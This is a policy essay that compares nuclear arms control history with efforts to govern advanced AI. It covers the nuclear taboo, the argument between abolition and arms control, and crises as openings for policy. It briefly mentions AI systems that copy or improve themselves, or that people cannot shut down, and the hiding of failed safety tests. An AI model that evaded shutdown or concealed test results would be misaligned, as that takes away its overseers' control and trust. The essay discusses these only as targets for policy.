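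But officials also respond to voters. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) told some British members of parliament and British and American officials that the public supported a strike, and told others that it did not. Those told of high public support were noticeably more willing to endorse first use against a country without nuclear weapons. Leaders who hold a norm are therefore more likely to keep to it if voters hold it too.

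### Russia's threats since 2022

When Vladimir Putin began his invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, he threatened that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) describes an immediate and almost universal pushback. The UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to "deplore" the alert, and Russian officials soon denied having any plans to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

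Moscow felt that it had to explain itself, as one would expect if a norm existed. This is weaker evidence that the norm prevented an attack, because although Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, its most powerful supporters do, and the United States warned Russia of severe consequences. The threats also continued despite the criticism, and in November 2024 Russia widened the conditions under which its doctrine allows nuclear use. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) interprets Putin's latest threats as an attempt to bully other countries, not a sign that he wants nuclear war.

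The threats do not seem to have made ordinary Russians more willing to use nuclear weapons. A survey experiment summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* found that their support for using them against NATO countries was stable after the invasion. So the norm against using nuclear weapons has survived nearly five years of threats, but the norm against threatening to use them is evidently much weaker.

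### How the bomb became shameful

Nuclear weapons did not carry a stigma from the start. Soon after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, about 86 per cent of Americans approved of them. Tannenwald explains that experience in the Second World War supported two views of the new weapon. People could see it as a bigger version of the bombs that had burned Tokyo, or as something like poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War and then mostly avoided. The Franck Report, written by scientists, expressed the hope that people would see it as they saw gas.

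One step was to put the weapon in a separate category. In 1948 a UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons. Vannevar Bush, who had drafted an early version of the phrase for the American government in 1945, later said he had mainly meant biological weapons. Once people accepted the category, Dulles had to persuade them that a small atomic bomb did not belong in it.

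Campaigners also described what the weapon did to people. News about fallout made the bomb seem less like an explosive and more like a poison. General Groves seems to have foreseen this danger, since he and the War Department had tried to play down radiation sickness in Japan.

Research is divided on whether such descriptions still work. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, reports that reminders of international law or of the weapons' inhumane effects reduce Americans' support for using them. But when Sagan and Valentino gave people arguments from both sides, legal and moral appeals had little effect. The argument that held up, according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, was that an American strike would set a precedent and others might then use nuclear weapons against the United States or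 its allies. Sagan and Valentino's experiment is closer to a real crisis, in which someone would argue for the strike.

Finally, a stigma restrains a government only if it fears the disapproval of the people who hold it. Dulles worried about allies such as Konrad Adenauer, who he said thought nuclear weapons were wrong on religious grounds. The Soviet Union helped strengthen the stigma for selfish reasons. It kept proposing a ban on nuclear use while building its own bombs, and in 1950 a communist-led peace council collected 500 million signatures for a petition against nuclear weapons. American officials dismissed this as propaganda, but felt obliged to keep talking about disarmament.

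In survey experiments described in Lawfare, Americans and Indians supported a nuclear strike by an ally or partner at least as much as one by their own government. A government that attacked a widely hated enemy with nuclear weapons might therefore face less condemnation from friendly countries than Dulles feared.

### Using the bomb and building it

The taboo covers the use of nuclear weapons, and it did not stop governments from building them or preparing to fire them. The American stockpile grew enormously in the 1950s, while the taboo was taking hold. By the 1960s officials widely accepted that the weapons were for deterrence and not for fighting. This view strengthened the taboo, but it also gave governments a respectable reason to keep their arsenals.

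Building nuclear weapons became shameful for most countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only five members may have them, and a government that seeks them secretly risks sanctions and isolation. Inspections support this norm, so its success does not show what shame could do alone. The 2017 prohibition treaty was meant to extend the stigma to all possession, but so far no country that has the weapons has joined.

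The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, went further by forbidding countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. Nixon had already given up the American programme in 1969, partly because his government saw little need for germs when it had nuclear weapons. Biological weapons seemed dispensable, which made agreement easier, as it had with missile defence in 1972.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. The stigma led the government to lie about the programme but didn't make it stop. A norm against building a weapon depends much more on inspection than a norm against using one,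 because a government can build a weapon in secret but can't use it in war without anyone noticing.

### The red lines call and the Statement on Superintelligence

Two appeals in the autumn of 2025 tried to establish norms of this kind for AI. The French Center for AI Safety and two partners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state or government. The signatories asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. As of early December 2025, no such agreement exists.

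The organisers did not endorse any particular red lines, but they gave eight examples. Four concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch or impersonate a human. The other four concern what AI systems can do, but only two of these would ban developing a system. One covers systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and the other covers systems that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of them.

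As with nuclear weapons, governments have so far been more willing to restrict how they use AI than to stop building it. The organisers point out that the United States and China have agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, have opposed using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published that October, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but also Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama.

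### Can a norm work without a threshold?

The nuclear taboo has a clear threshold, the detonation of a bomb, but superintelligence has no equivalent. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks, and a company might learn that it had built such a system only after training it. Engineers therefore could not tell from a ban on superintelligence which experiments to refuse.

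Red lines on particular abilities are more precise, but people already disagree about what they cover. In the online discussion of the call, one critic objected that the line on self-replication could cover harmless programs that copy parts of themselves. Another asked what counts as self-improvement when companies already use AI to write code and train models. If the rule only requires human authorisation, a company could comply by having someone approve whatever the AI proposes.

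A taboo can form around a line that is unclear at first. Dulles could reasonably argue against the boundary between nuclear and conventional weapons, which seems obvious now, because some nuclear weapons were small. People settled on "no nuclear weapons at all" partly because it was easier to agree on than any limit on size. AI campaigners could likewise choose a simple threshold, such as a score on an agreed test, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. But they would have to revise it as models changed, and people find it hard to feel strongly about a threshold that keeps moving.

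AI's many welcome uses are a bigger obstacle to stigmatising it. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, thinks a global treaty could help stigmatise dangerous AI, but notes that nuclear weapons are confined to military security while AI affects all of society. McNamara suggests starting with narrow military dangers, such as autonomous weapons. The biological weapons ban faced a similar problem because the same microbes can make vaccines and weapons, so it bans microbes only in types and quantities with no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". That rule would not help with superintelligence, because the companies building it have peaceful purposes and campaigners fear it would escape control anyway.

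The nuclear taboo also grew stronger each time a government had a reason to use the bomb and did not. A norm against building superintelligence can't yet grow that way, because companies trying to build it have not shown restraint just by failing so far. It would help if a company publicly declined to take a particular step it could have taken.

Campaigners would probably do better to stigmatise specific conduct than AI or superintelligence in general. For example, they could try to make it disgraceful to let models run AI research that no person can stop, or to release a model after hiding a failed safety test. Most people could condemn either without giving up anything they like about AI. A company could do either without outsiders knowing, so the campaign would also need disclosure rules and access for independent evaluators.

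The survey evidence suggests that campaigners should focus first on the executives, researchers and officials who would have to refuse to go ahead with dangerous AI. Voters might oppose such AI in general but accept it if told that it would save American lives. It may be worth testing on both groups the argument that an American company that hands its research over to AI sets a precedent, making it easier for a Chinese company to do the same. Campaigners should also expect companies to present a risky system as the responsible alternative to a rival's, since the smaller nuclear strike in the 2024 survey won support because it was compared with a larger one.

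## Abolition against arms control as the movement's goal

The campaigns against nuclear testing, missile defence and nuclear missiles in Europe all sought limited measures, although many campaigners wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Activists have argued since the 1940s over whether such measures bring abolition closer or help governments avoid it. AI campaigners now have a similar argument about whether to demand a ban on superintelligence or work for modest laws that could pass.

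### The case on each side

Abolitionists point out that a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year (nobody knows the real figure), the chance of at least one war over a century would be 63 per cent. A treaty that permanently halved the yearly risk would still leave a 39 per cent chance. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) quotes Xolisa Mabhongo, an ambassador from South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. He told a UN conference in November 2026 that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons for ever without anyone using them "defies credibility".

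Abolitionists also think limits make the weapons respectable, because a government that stays under an agreed ceiling can present itself as a responsible owner. Melissa Parke, who runs the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), told the same conference that "there is no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability."

Arms controllers can reply that the yearly risk need not stay constant. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every 20 years, the total chance of war would never exceed about a third, however long the weapons existed. That is still a terrible risk, but a constant yearly risk would make war almost certain eventually. This argument depends on governments continuing to reduce the danger, so it looks weaker now that the main treaties have lapsed.

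Arms controllers also doubt that a world without nuclear weapons would be stable. Ten hidden Russian warheads would change very little while the United States had 1,550 deployed, but they would make Russia the only nuclear power if nobody else had any. Inspectors would therefore have to find almost every warhead. Jonathan Schell suggested in *The Abolition* (1984) that disarmed countries could keep the ability to rebuild their weapons quickly, so that a cheat would gain only a short lead. Thomas Schelling, the arms control theorist, objected in 2009 that countries would then plan to race each other to rebuild in a crisis.

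Their last objection is that officials rarely seek advice from people who think the whole policy is illegitimate. The scientists who shaped the ABM Treaty had accepted deterrence, at least for the time being.

### Unilateralists and moderates

American peace activists dealt with the dispute in 1957 by forming two organisations. SANE asked for an end to nuclear tests. The pacifists who became the Committee for Nonviolent Action opposed the weapons themselves and were willing to break the law. In 1958 Albert Bigelow, a former naval officer, set out with three others to sail a small boat, the *Golden Rule*, into the Pacific test zone, and the authorities jailed them in Hawaii. The split let each group use the methods that suited it. Norman Cousins of SANE could later carry messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, who probably would not have accepted Bigelow in that role.

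In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in 1958, wanted the country to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. The Labour Party conference voted for this in 1960 against the wishes of the party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, who got the vote reversed a year later.

American abolitionists and arms controllers could both support the freeze in the 1980s because both could treat a halt as a first step. The Catholic bishops, for example, accepted deterrence only as a temporary stage on the way to disarmament.

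British campaigners had no such compromise. Polls found that many more Britons opposed American cruise missiles than supported giving up Britain's own nuclear weapons, but Labour's 1983 manifesto promised both to refuse the missiles and to give up the weapons. Margaret Thatcher could attack the less popular promise instead of defending the missiles. Labour lost heavily, though it was also badly divided and Thatcher had recently won the Falklands War. The party dropped unilateral disarmament in 1989.

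### Four former officials and New START

In January 2007, four people who had helped run American nuclear policy endorsed abolition in the *Wall Street Journal*: former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former defence secretary William Perry, and Sam Nunn, who had chaired the Senate's armed services committee. They feared that terrorists would get a bomb and that deterrence would become harder as more countries acquired one. *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2011) reprinted the article and its sequels.

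In their 2007 op-ed "A World Free of Nuclear Weapons," George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn tried to end the argument between abolition and arms control by calling for both. They listed conventional steps, including longer warning times, smaller arsenals, ratification of the comprehensive test ban and better security for bomb material. They thought other countries would not see these steps as fair unless abolition was the stated goal. They also wrote that "without the actions, the vision will not be perceived as realistic or possible."

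The abolitionist David Krieger welcomed the article within two days. In *Four Cold Warriors' plea for a nuclear-free world*, Krieger (2007) was more amazed by who was making the proposals than by the proposals themselves. A year later the four could name 14 other former secretaries of state, defence secretaries and national security advisers who had indicated general support. Perry also helped persuade Barack Obama to adopt the goal during his presidential campaign, according to Physics Today's *Obama aiming for a nuclear weapons free world*. So demanding abolition does not always mean losing access. However, these men had built their access over decades and no longer had jobs to lose.

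Obama promised in Prague on 5 April 2009 to seek a world without nuclear weapons, though "perhaps not in my lifetime". He also promised to keep an effective arsenal for as long as such weapons existed (Obama 2009, *Remarks of President Barack Obama (Excerpts)*). Both promises were at issue in the Senate in 2010, when he needed two-thirds of the votes to ratify New START.

New START's cuts were modest, and its inspections were probably worth more. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, down from a range of 1,700 to 2,200 set by a 2002 agreement. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, noted for the defence think tank CSBA that it also counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward* supported the treaty but acknowledged that it did not require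 either country to destroy a single warhead.

According to *New START and Nuclear Modernization* (Reif, 2010), the Obama administration sent the Senate the New START treaty in May 2010, together with a ten-year plan to spend $80 billion on warheads and the factories and laboratories that support them, and $100 billion on missiles, submarines and bombers. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who led on the issue, questioned whether the money was enough and whether Obama would keep spending it. In November the administration added another $5 billion. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed.

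It is unclear whether the money bought the votes. During the final debate, Kyl said modernisation was "independent of the ratification of the treaty", according to the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4892, as Modified* (2010). He also complained that about a quarter of the latest increase would go on unfunded pensions. Six weeks later, he told the Senate that modernisation had been "closely tied" to its support for the treaty, although he had voted against it himself (Kyl, 2011, *New START Treaty*). Two Republican supporters, Jake Garn and Brent Scowcroft, described the bargain more openly, writing that the treaty allowed some Democrats to accept spending on nuclear weapons and some Republicans to accept arms control.

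Abolitionists regard this as proof that arms control strengthens the arsenal. An ICAN campaigner complained in The Nation's *Rebuilding the Antinuclear Movement* that Presidents Clinton and Obama both promised billions for nuclear weapons to get treaties ratified, and that the Senate never ratified Clinton's test ban. The cost of U.S. nuclear forces has grown, and the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) puts it at $946 billion over ten years.

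It is hard to say how much of that spending was a concession to get New START ratified. The 2010 plan left out much of the cost of a new bomber and a new land-based missile, but Obama's administration later started both programmes. It also put off an expensive plutonium building at Los Alamos in 2012, despite having promised it. Even so, the abolitionists have a point. Obama's talk of abolition may even have led senators to demand more, since it gave them a reason to doubt that he would maintain the arsenal without a written commitment.

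### ICAN and the ban treaty

ICAN, founded in 2007, stopped trying to persuade the nuclear powers first. It worked with sympathetic governments, academics and international organisations to shift attention from military strategy to what a nuclear explosion does to people. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on the subject in 2013 and 2014. Supporters then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. The usual disarmament forums work by consensus, so any nuclear power can block a treaty there.

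The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies stayed away from the negotiations. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, make, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

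In September 2025 the number of countries that had signed or joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) reached 99, a majority of the world's states (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold*, 2025). By November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states had signed or joined. Support is often high even in regions with nuclear-armed states. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 33 of Asia's 45 states as supporters. The region's five nuclear powers oppose the treaty, as do Japan and South Korea, which depend on American protection.

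The ban treaty has not removed any warheads, and nearly all its members had already promised under the NPT not to acquire them. ICAN expects the treaty to work indirectly, by extending the stigma against using nuclear weapons to possessing them. ICAN asks banks and pension funds to stop investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, and asks cities and members of parliament to press their governments to join the treaty. Within about a year of the treaty's adoption, more than 900 parliamentarians had signed ICAN's pledge, but no member of the US House of Representatives had.

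There is little evidence for opponents' claim, reported in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, that the ban treaty is divisive and could undermine the NPT. NPT members have failed to agree at three review conferences in a row, but the first failure came in 2015, before the ban treaty existed. That dispute was about a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 dispute was about a Ukrainian nuclear power station that Russia had occupied.

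### Three tests in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Hours later, President Trump called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a new treaty (DW, 2026). In *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Liang (2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. Liang also reports that an American official pointed out that the United States could deploy more weapons from its reserve, and that China refused to join disarmament talks until the two larger powers had made cuts.

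The NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreement. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the failure mainly to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. But the five recognised nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, had already worked together to cut specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the nuclear powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously.

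The ban treaty's members reached agreement more easily at their first review conference, which closed on 4 December, partly because the states with the most to give up were absent. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), they adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

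New START did more to restrain weapons than the ban treaty has, because it bound the two countries that owned most of them. But its limits have now expired, while the spending that helped it through the Senate continues. The ban treaty has no expiry date and required little from its supporters beyond their time, so it could still prove worthwhile if even one nuclear power joined, though nothing so far suggests that any is about to.

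### When an extreme demand helps a moderate one

Abolitionists may help campaigners who want a more limited measure. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. In the 1980s Herbert Haines found that moderate American civil rights groups had received more money from outside donors as other Black activists became more radical. Officials alarmed by a radical demand may settle with the people who want less. The effect can also be negative if opponents persuade the public that the moderates secretly share the radicals' goals.

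In a 2022 study of the animal rights and climate movements, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found experimentally that people supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical one, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical tactics, such as damaging property, produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not. A group that calmly demands abolition may therefore do little to increase support for more moderate groups.

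The freeze campaign is probably the best example of a positive effect in the nuclear case. Reagan's officials did not want a freeze, but the campaign's ballot victories made it politically risky to ignore and hurried them into arms talks. Labour's 1983 manifesto shows how the effect can turn negative. Voters who disliked cruise missiles could not vote Labour without also voting to give up Britain's nuclear weapons.

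The ban treaty does not seem to have had a positive effect on the nuclear powers, even by making ordinary arms control look like an attractive compromise. At the NPT conference in May, they cut even small commitments from the text. They might have offered even less without the ban treaty, but they had little reason to fear it, since its supporters could not vote their leaders out or withhold anything those countries needed.

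So an extreme demand seems most likely to help when it threatens something decision-makers value and they can satisfy a separate, moderate group instead. It is most likely to do harm when the same party or organisation makes both the extreme and the moderate demands.

### Banning superintelligence or regulating AI

The Sanders-Casar bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence, is the AI policy proposal closest to abolition. Incremental measures have already become law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation,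 according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Such laws have sometimes met opposition despite being moderate. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety protocols, annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Several leading AI companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which left out the audits and the shutdown requirement. That counts against the view of some campaigners for a pause that asking for less gains nothing because companies will resist any serious rule. The stronger bill may have made the weaker one easier to accept, although Newsom had also commissioned an expert report that recommended more transparency.

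International agreement has been weaker still. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Like the nuclear ban treaty, the Paris Call lacks major powers, and its terms are softer than New START's.

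SB 53 and RAISE are weaker than arms control. New START capped weapons and let inspectors count them, whereas these measures mostly require companies to describe what they are doing. A company that publishes its safety framework can still build a model of any size. An AI law closer to arms control would limit something, such as the computing power used in training, and let outsiders check compliance.

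The two sides in AI also disagree about less than their nuclear counterparts do. Many nuclear arms controllers think nuclear weapons prevent wars and would keep some even if abolition were possible. Few people who work on AI disclosure laws think uncontrolled superintelligence is needed to prevent wars, and many would presumably accept a ban if they thought it could pass and other countries would obey it. They disagree with the abolitionists mostly about tactics, so the two sides should find it easier to co-operate. And not every proposed ban is absolute, since the Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for lifting the one it proposes.

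AI campaigners could copy the 1957 division of labour, with separate organisations asking for a ban and for disclosure rules. This would work best if the organisations were really separate, because if the same donors and staff are behind both, companies can say, with some justification, that the disclosure rules are a first step towards the ban. Groups that want both would do better to say so openly, as Shultz and his colleagues did. An essay for Ploughshares, an American foundation that works against nuclear weapons, similarly advises today's nuclear campaigners to welcome any step that reduces the danger but link it to the goal of elimination.

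An incremental AI law could include such a link by specifying, for instance, which test results or incidents would require a company to stop training a model until regulators had reviewed it. Companies would fight that clause harder than the rest, and campaigners might have to drop it to get any law passed.

Campaigners should be more careful about what they offer in return. The obvious bargain in Washington would be a national disclosure law that also cancelled stronger state laws, a concession AI companies would value highly. But a later Congress could weaken or repeal the disclosure rules, and the states would then have to start again. If campaigners accept such a bargain at all, they should insist that the ban on state laws ends whenever the national rules do. New START's supporters got no similar promise that the weapons spending would end if the treaty did.

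## Crises and accidents as openings for policy

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial test ban nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, having failed to agree on any ban in the previous four years. Many people in AI safety hope for a similar opening after a "warning shot", an incident serious enough to alarm governments but small enough to recover from. Some nuclear shocks led to restraint, but others sped up the arms race, and some of the most frightening changed very little because hardly anyone knew about them.

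### How a policy window opens

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed that governments change policy when three conditions hold at once: officials recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and the political mood favours action. He called the short period when this happens a policy window.

A disaster can create an opening for policy by forcing a problem onto the agenda. Kingdon called this a focusing event, and Thomas Birkland later defined the term more strictly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his definition. The event must be sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of future harm. The harm must fall on a particular place or community, and officials and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland speaks only of "potential" focusing events because nobody can predict how much attention one will get.

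The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months later. American school shootings get enormous attention but seldom change the law, because rival groups quickly offer competing accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for new policy, and officials more often act after several similar events.

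Between shocks, policy can stay the same for years because a small group controls both how people define an issue and who decides on it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) calls this control a policy monopoly. The Atomic Energy Commission nearly had one over nuclear advice in the 1950s.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for days both governments prepared for war. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

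Some of the worst dangers of the Cuban Missile Crisis came from events that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) describes how an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace on 27 October 1962, ran out of fuel and glided home to Alaska. Khrushchev asked Kennedy the next day whether Soviet forces might have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber. The same day as the flight, the US Navy dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, and at one point Kennedy had to decide how to answer two contradictory letters.

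In the letters that settled the Cuban missile crisis, reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev asked to continue talks on disarmament, and Kennedy suggested giving priority to a test ban and the problem of nuclear proliferation. Two months later, in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) wrote that perhaps only people responsible for these weapons "fully realize the awful devastation their use would bring". Such letters are partly diplomacy, but Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission at the time, also held that trust between the two leaders began to grow when the crisis ended peacefully, according to the summary of his *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*.

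Proposals for a direct line between Washington and Moscow went back to at least 1958. A presidential task force had recommended one, but neither the military nor the State Department approved it until the Cuban missile crisis overcame their objections, according to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*. The United States formally proposed the hotline in December 1962, and the two sides signed an agreement on 20 June 1963. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, calls it the first bilateral arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The hotline was useful but did not always reduce tensions. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Kosygin used it to threaten military action, and President Johnson responded by moving a fleet towards Syria.

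The two leaders were also close to a partial test ban before the crisis. The transcript of a White House *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* shows Kennedy reading a new letter in which Khrushchev welcomed what he took to be American agreement to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, with a pause in underground tests as well. The crisis gave both leaders a reason to accept the part they could already agree on, but it did not settle the dispute over inspections, so the final treaty left out underground tests.

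### The autumn of 1983

Relations were nearly as bad again in 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. In November NATO practised its procedures for launching nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft on alert. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argues instead that Soviet leaders did not really expect an attack.

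Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, on 10 October, about six weeks before some 100 million Americans saw it. He wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". But he concluded that America had to both keep a deterrent and prevent nuclear war, so the film did not turn him against his arms build-up. On 18 November, a week after Able Archer ended, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that his government ought to reassure them.

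Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* that these events helped produce Reagan's conciliatory speech of January 1984. His diary is good evidence that they affected how he felt, but weaker evidence that they changed policy, since some of his advisers already wanted a softer approach and he was about to run for re-election. No treaty followed for four years, partly because the Soviets had left the missile talks and Andropov was dying.

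### Chernobyl's effect on Gorbachev

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Moscow admitted it only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had agreed on two treaties, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. *When have warning shots led to international …*, in the newsletter The Option Space, gives much of the credit to the International Atomic Energy Agency, because both blocs already belonged to it and its staff could draft a treaty quickly. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which did no harm abroad, had not led to a treaty.

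Chernobyl's effect on arms control was less direct. Gorbachev said on television on 14 May that the accident had shown again what an abyss nuclear war would open. He extended a Soviet pause in nuclear testing and offered to meet Reagan, in Hiroshima if necessary, to agree on a test ban. The United States kept testing. Gorbachev had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January, before the accident, so Chernobyl strengthened a view he already held.

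The 1986 Chernobyl accident may have helped arms control verification. The delay in admitting it embarrassed Gorbachev's government, and that September, Soviet negotiators in Stockholm accepted on-site inspections of military exercises, which Moscow had long resisted. The timing suggests a connection, though Gorbachev already wanted more openness.

### Shocks that sped up the race

The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, also prompted government action, but President Truman responded by going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. The essay *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes how Congress passed a large education act within a year and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. The government also sped up its missile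 programmes.

People who wanted a faster arms race had their proposals ready. Edward Teller had been pressing for a hydrogen bomb since the war, and the armed forces already had missile projects that needed money. After both shocks, the enemy seemed to be catching up, so moving faster looked like the safe response. In Cuba the danger came from the confrontation itself, so building more weapons was a less obvious answer. Even so, some Soviet officials concluded that they had backed down because they had too few long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union built many more.

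A shock that speeds up an arms race can also help arms control. Sputnik led Eisenhower to create the science advisory committee that later told him a test ban was feasible.

### Near misses that stayed secret

On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. The public did not learn of the incident until the 1990s. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The crash made the news, but an official assessment that a single switch had prevented a nuclear explosion stayed secret until 2013.

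A secret near miss can lead engineers to fix a satellite or a switch, but campaigners can't use it to press for policy changes, and outside experts who might have a better remedy never hear of it.

| Event | Did the public know? | Common interpretation | Proposal and sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test, 1949 | Yes, within weeks | The enemy is catching up | Hydrogen bomb; Teller and allies | Faster race |
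| Sputnik, 1957 | Yes | The enemy is ahead | Missiles and science funding; armed forces and Congress | Faster race, but also new science advisers |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Mostly | War could start by mistake | Hotline and test ban; both leaders, with test ban campaigners | Two agreements within a year |
| Petrov's false alarm, 1983 | No | None in public | None in public | No public response |
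| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes, after two days | Accidents cross borders | Accident treaties; the atomic energy agency | Two treaties within five months |

In these cases, a shock led to restraint when the public could see the danger, a proposal was ready, an organised sponsor pushed for that proposal, and people blamed a shared danger rather than their own country's slowness. Five famous events cannot establish a general rule, but *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) reached similar conclusions from a financial crisis, a cyberattack and a pandemic.

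### Why a fright may not slow a race

Getting people to favour restraint is probably the hardest condition to meet. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to explain why an AI accident might leave a race unchanged or speed it up.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that two countries are racing to build a powerful AI system. If the system is safe, the winner gains 100 and the loser gets nothing. If it causes a disaster, both lose 200, whoever built it. Each country thinks its own system would have a 10 per cent chance of disaster, so the winner can expect 70 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200). An accident then convinces both that each would lose 1,000 in a disaster.

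| | Expected result of winning | Expected result of losing | Advantage of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival equally risky (10%), before the accident | 70 | −20 | 90 |
| Rival equally risky (10%), after the accident | −10 | −100 | 90 |
| Rival thought riskier (20%), before the accident | 70 | −40 | 110 |
| Rival thought riskier (20%), after the accident | −10 | −200 | 190 |

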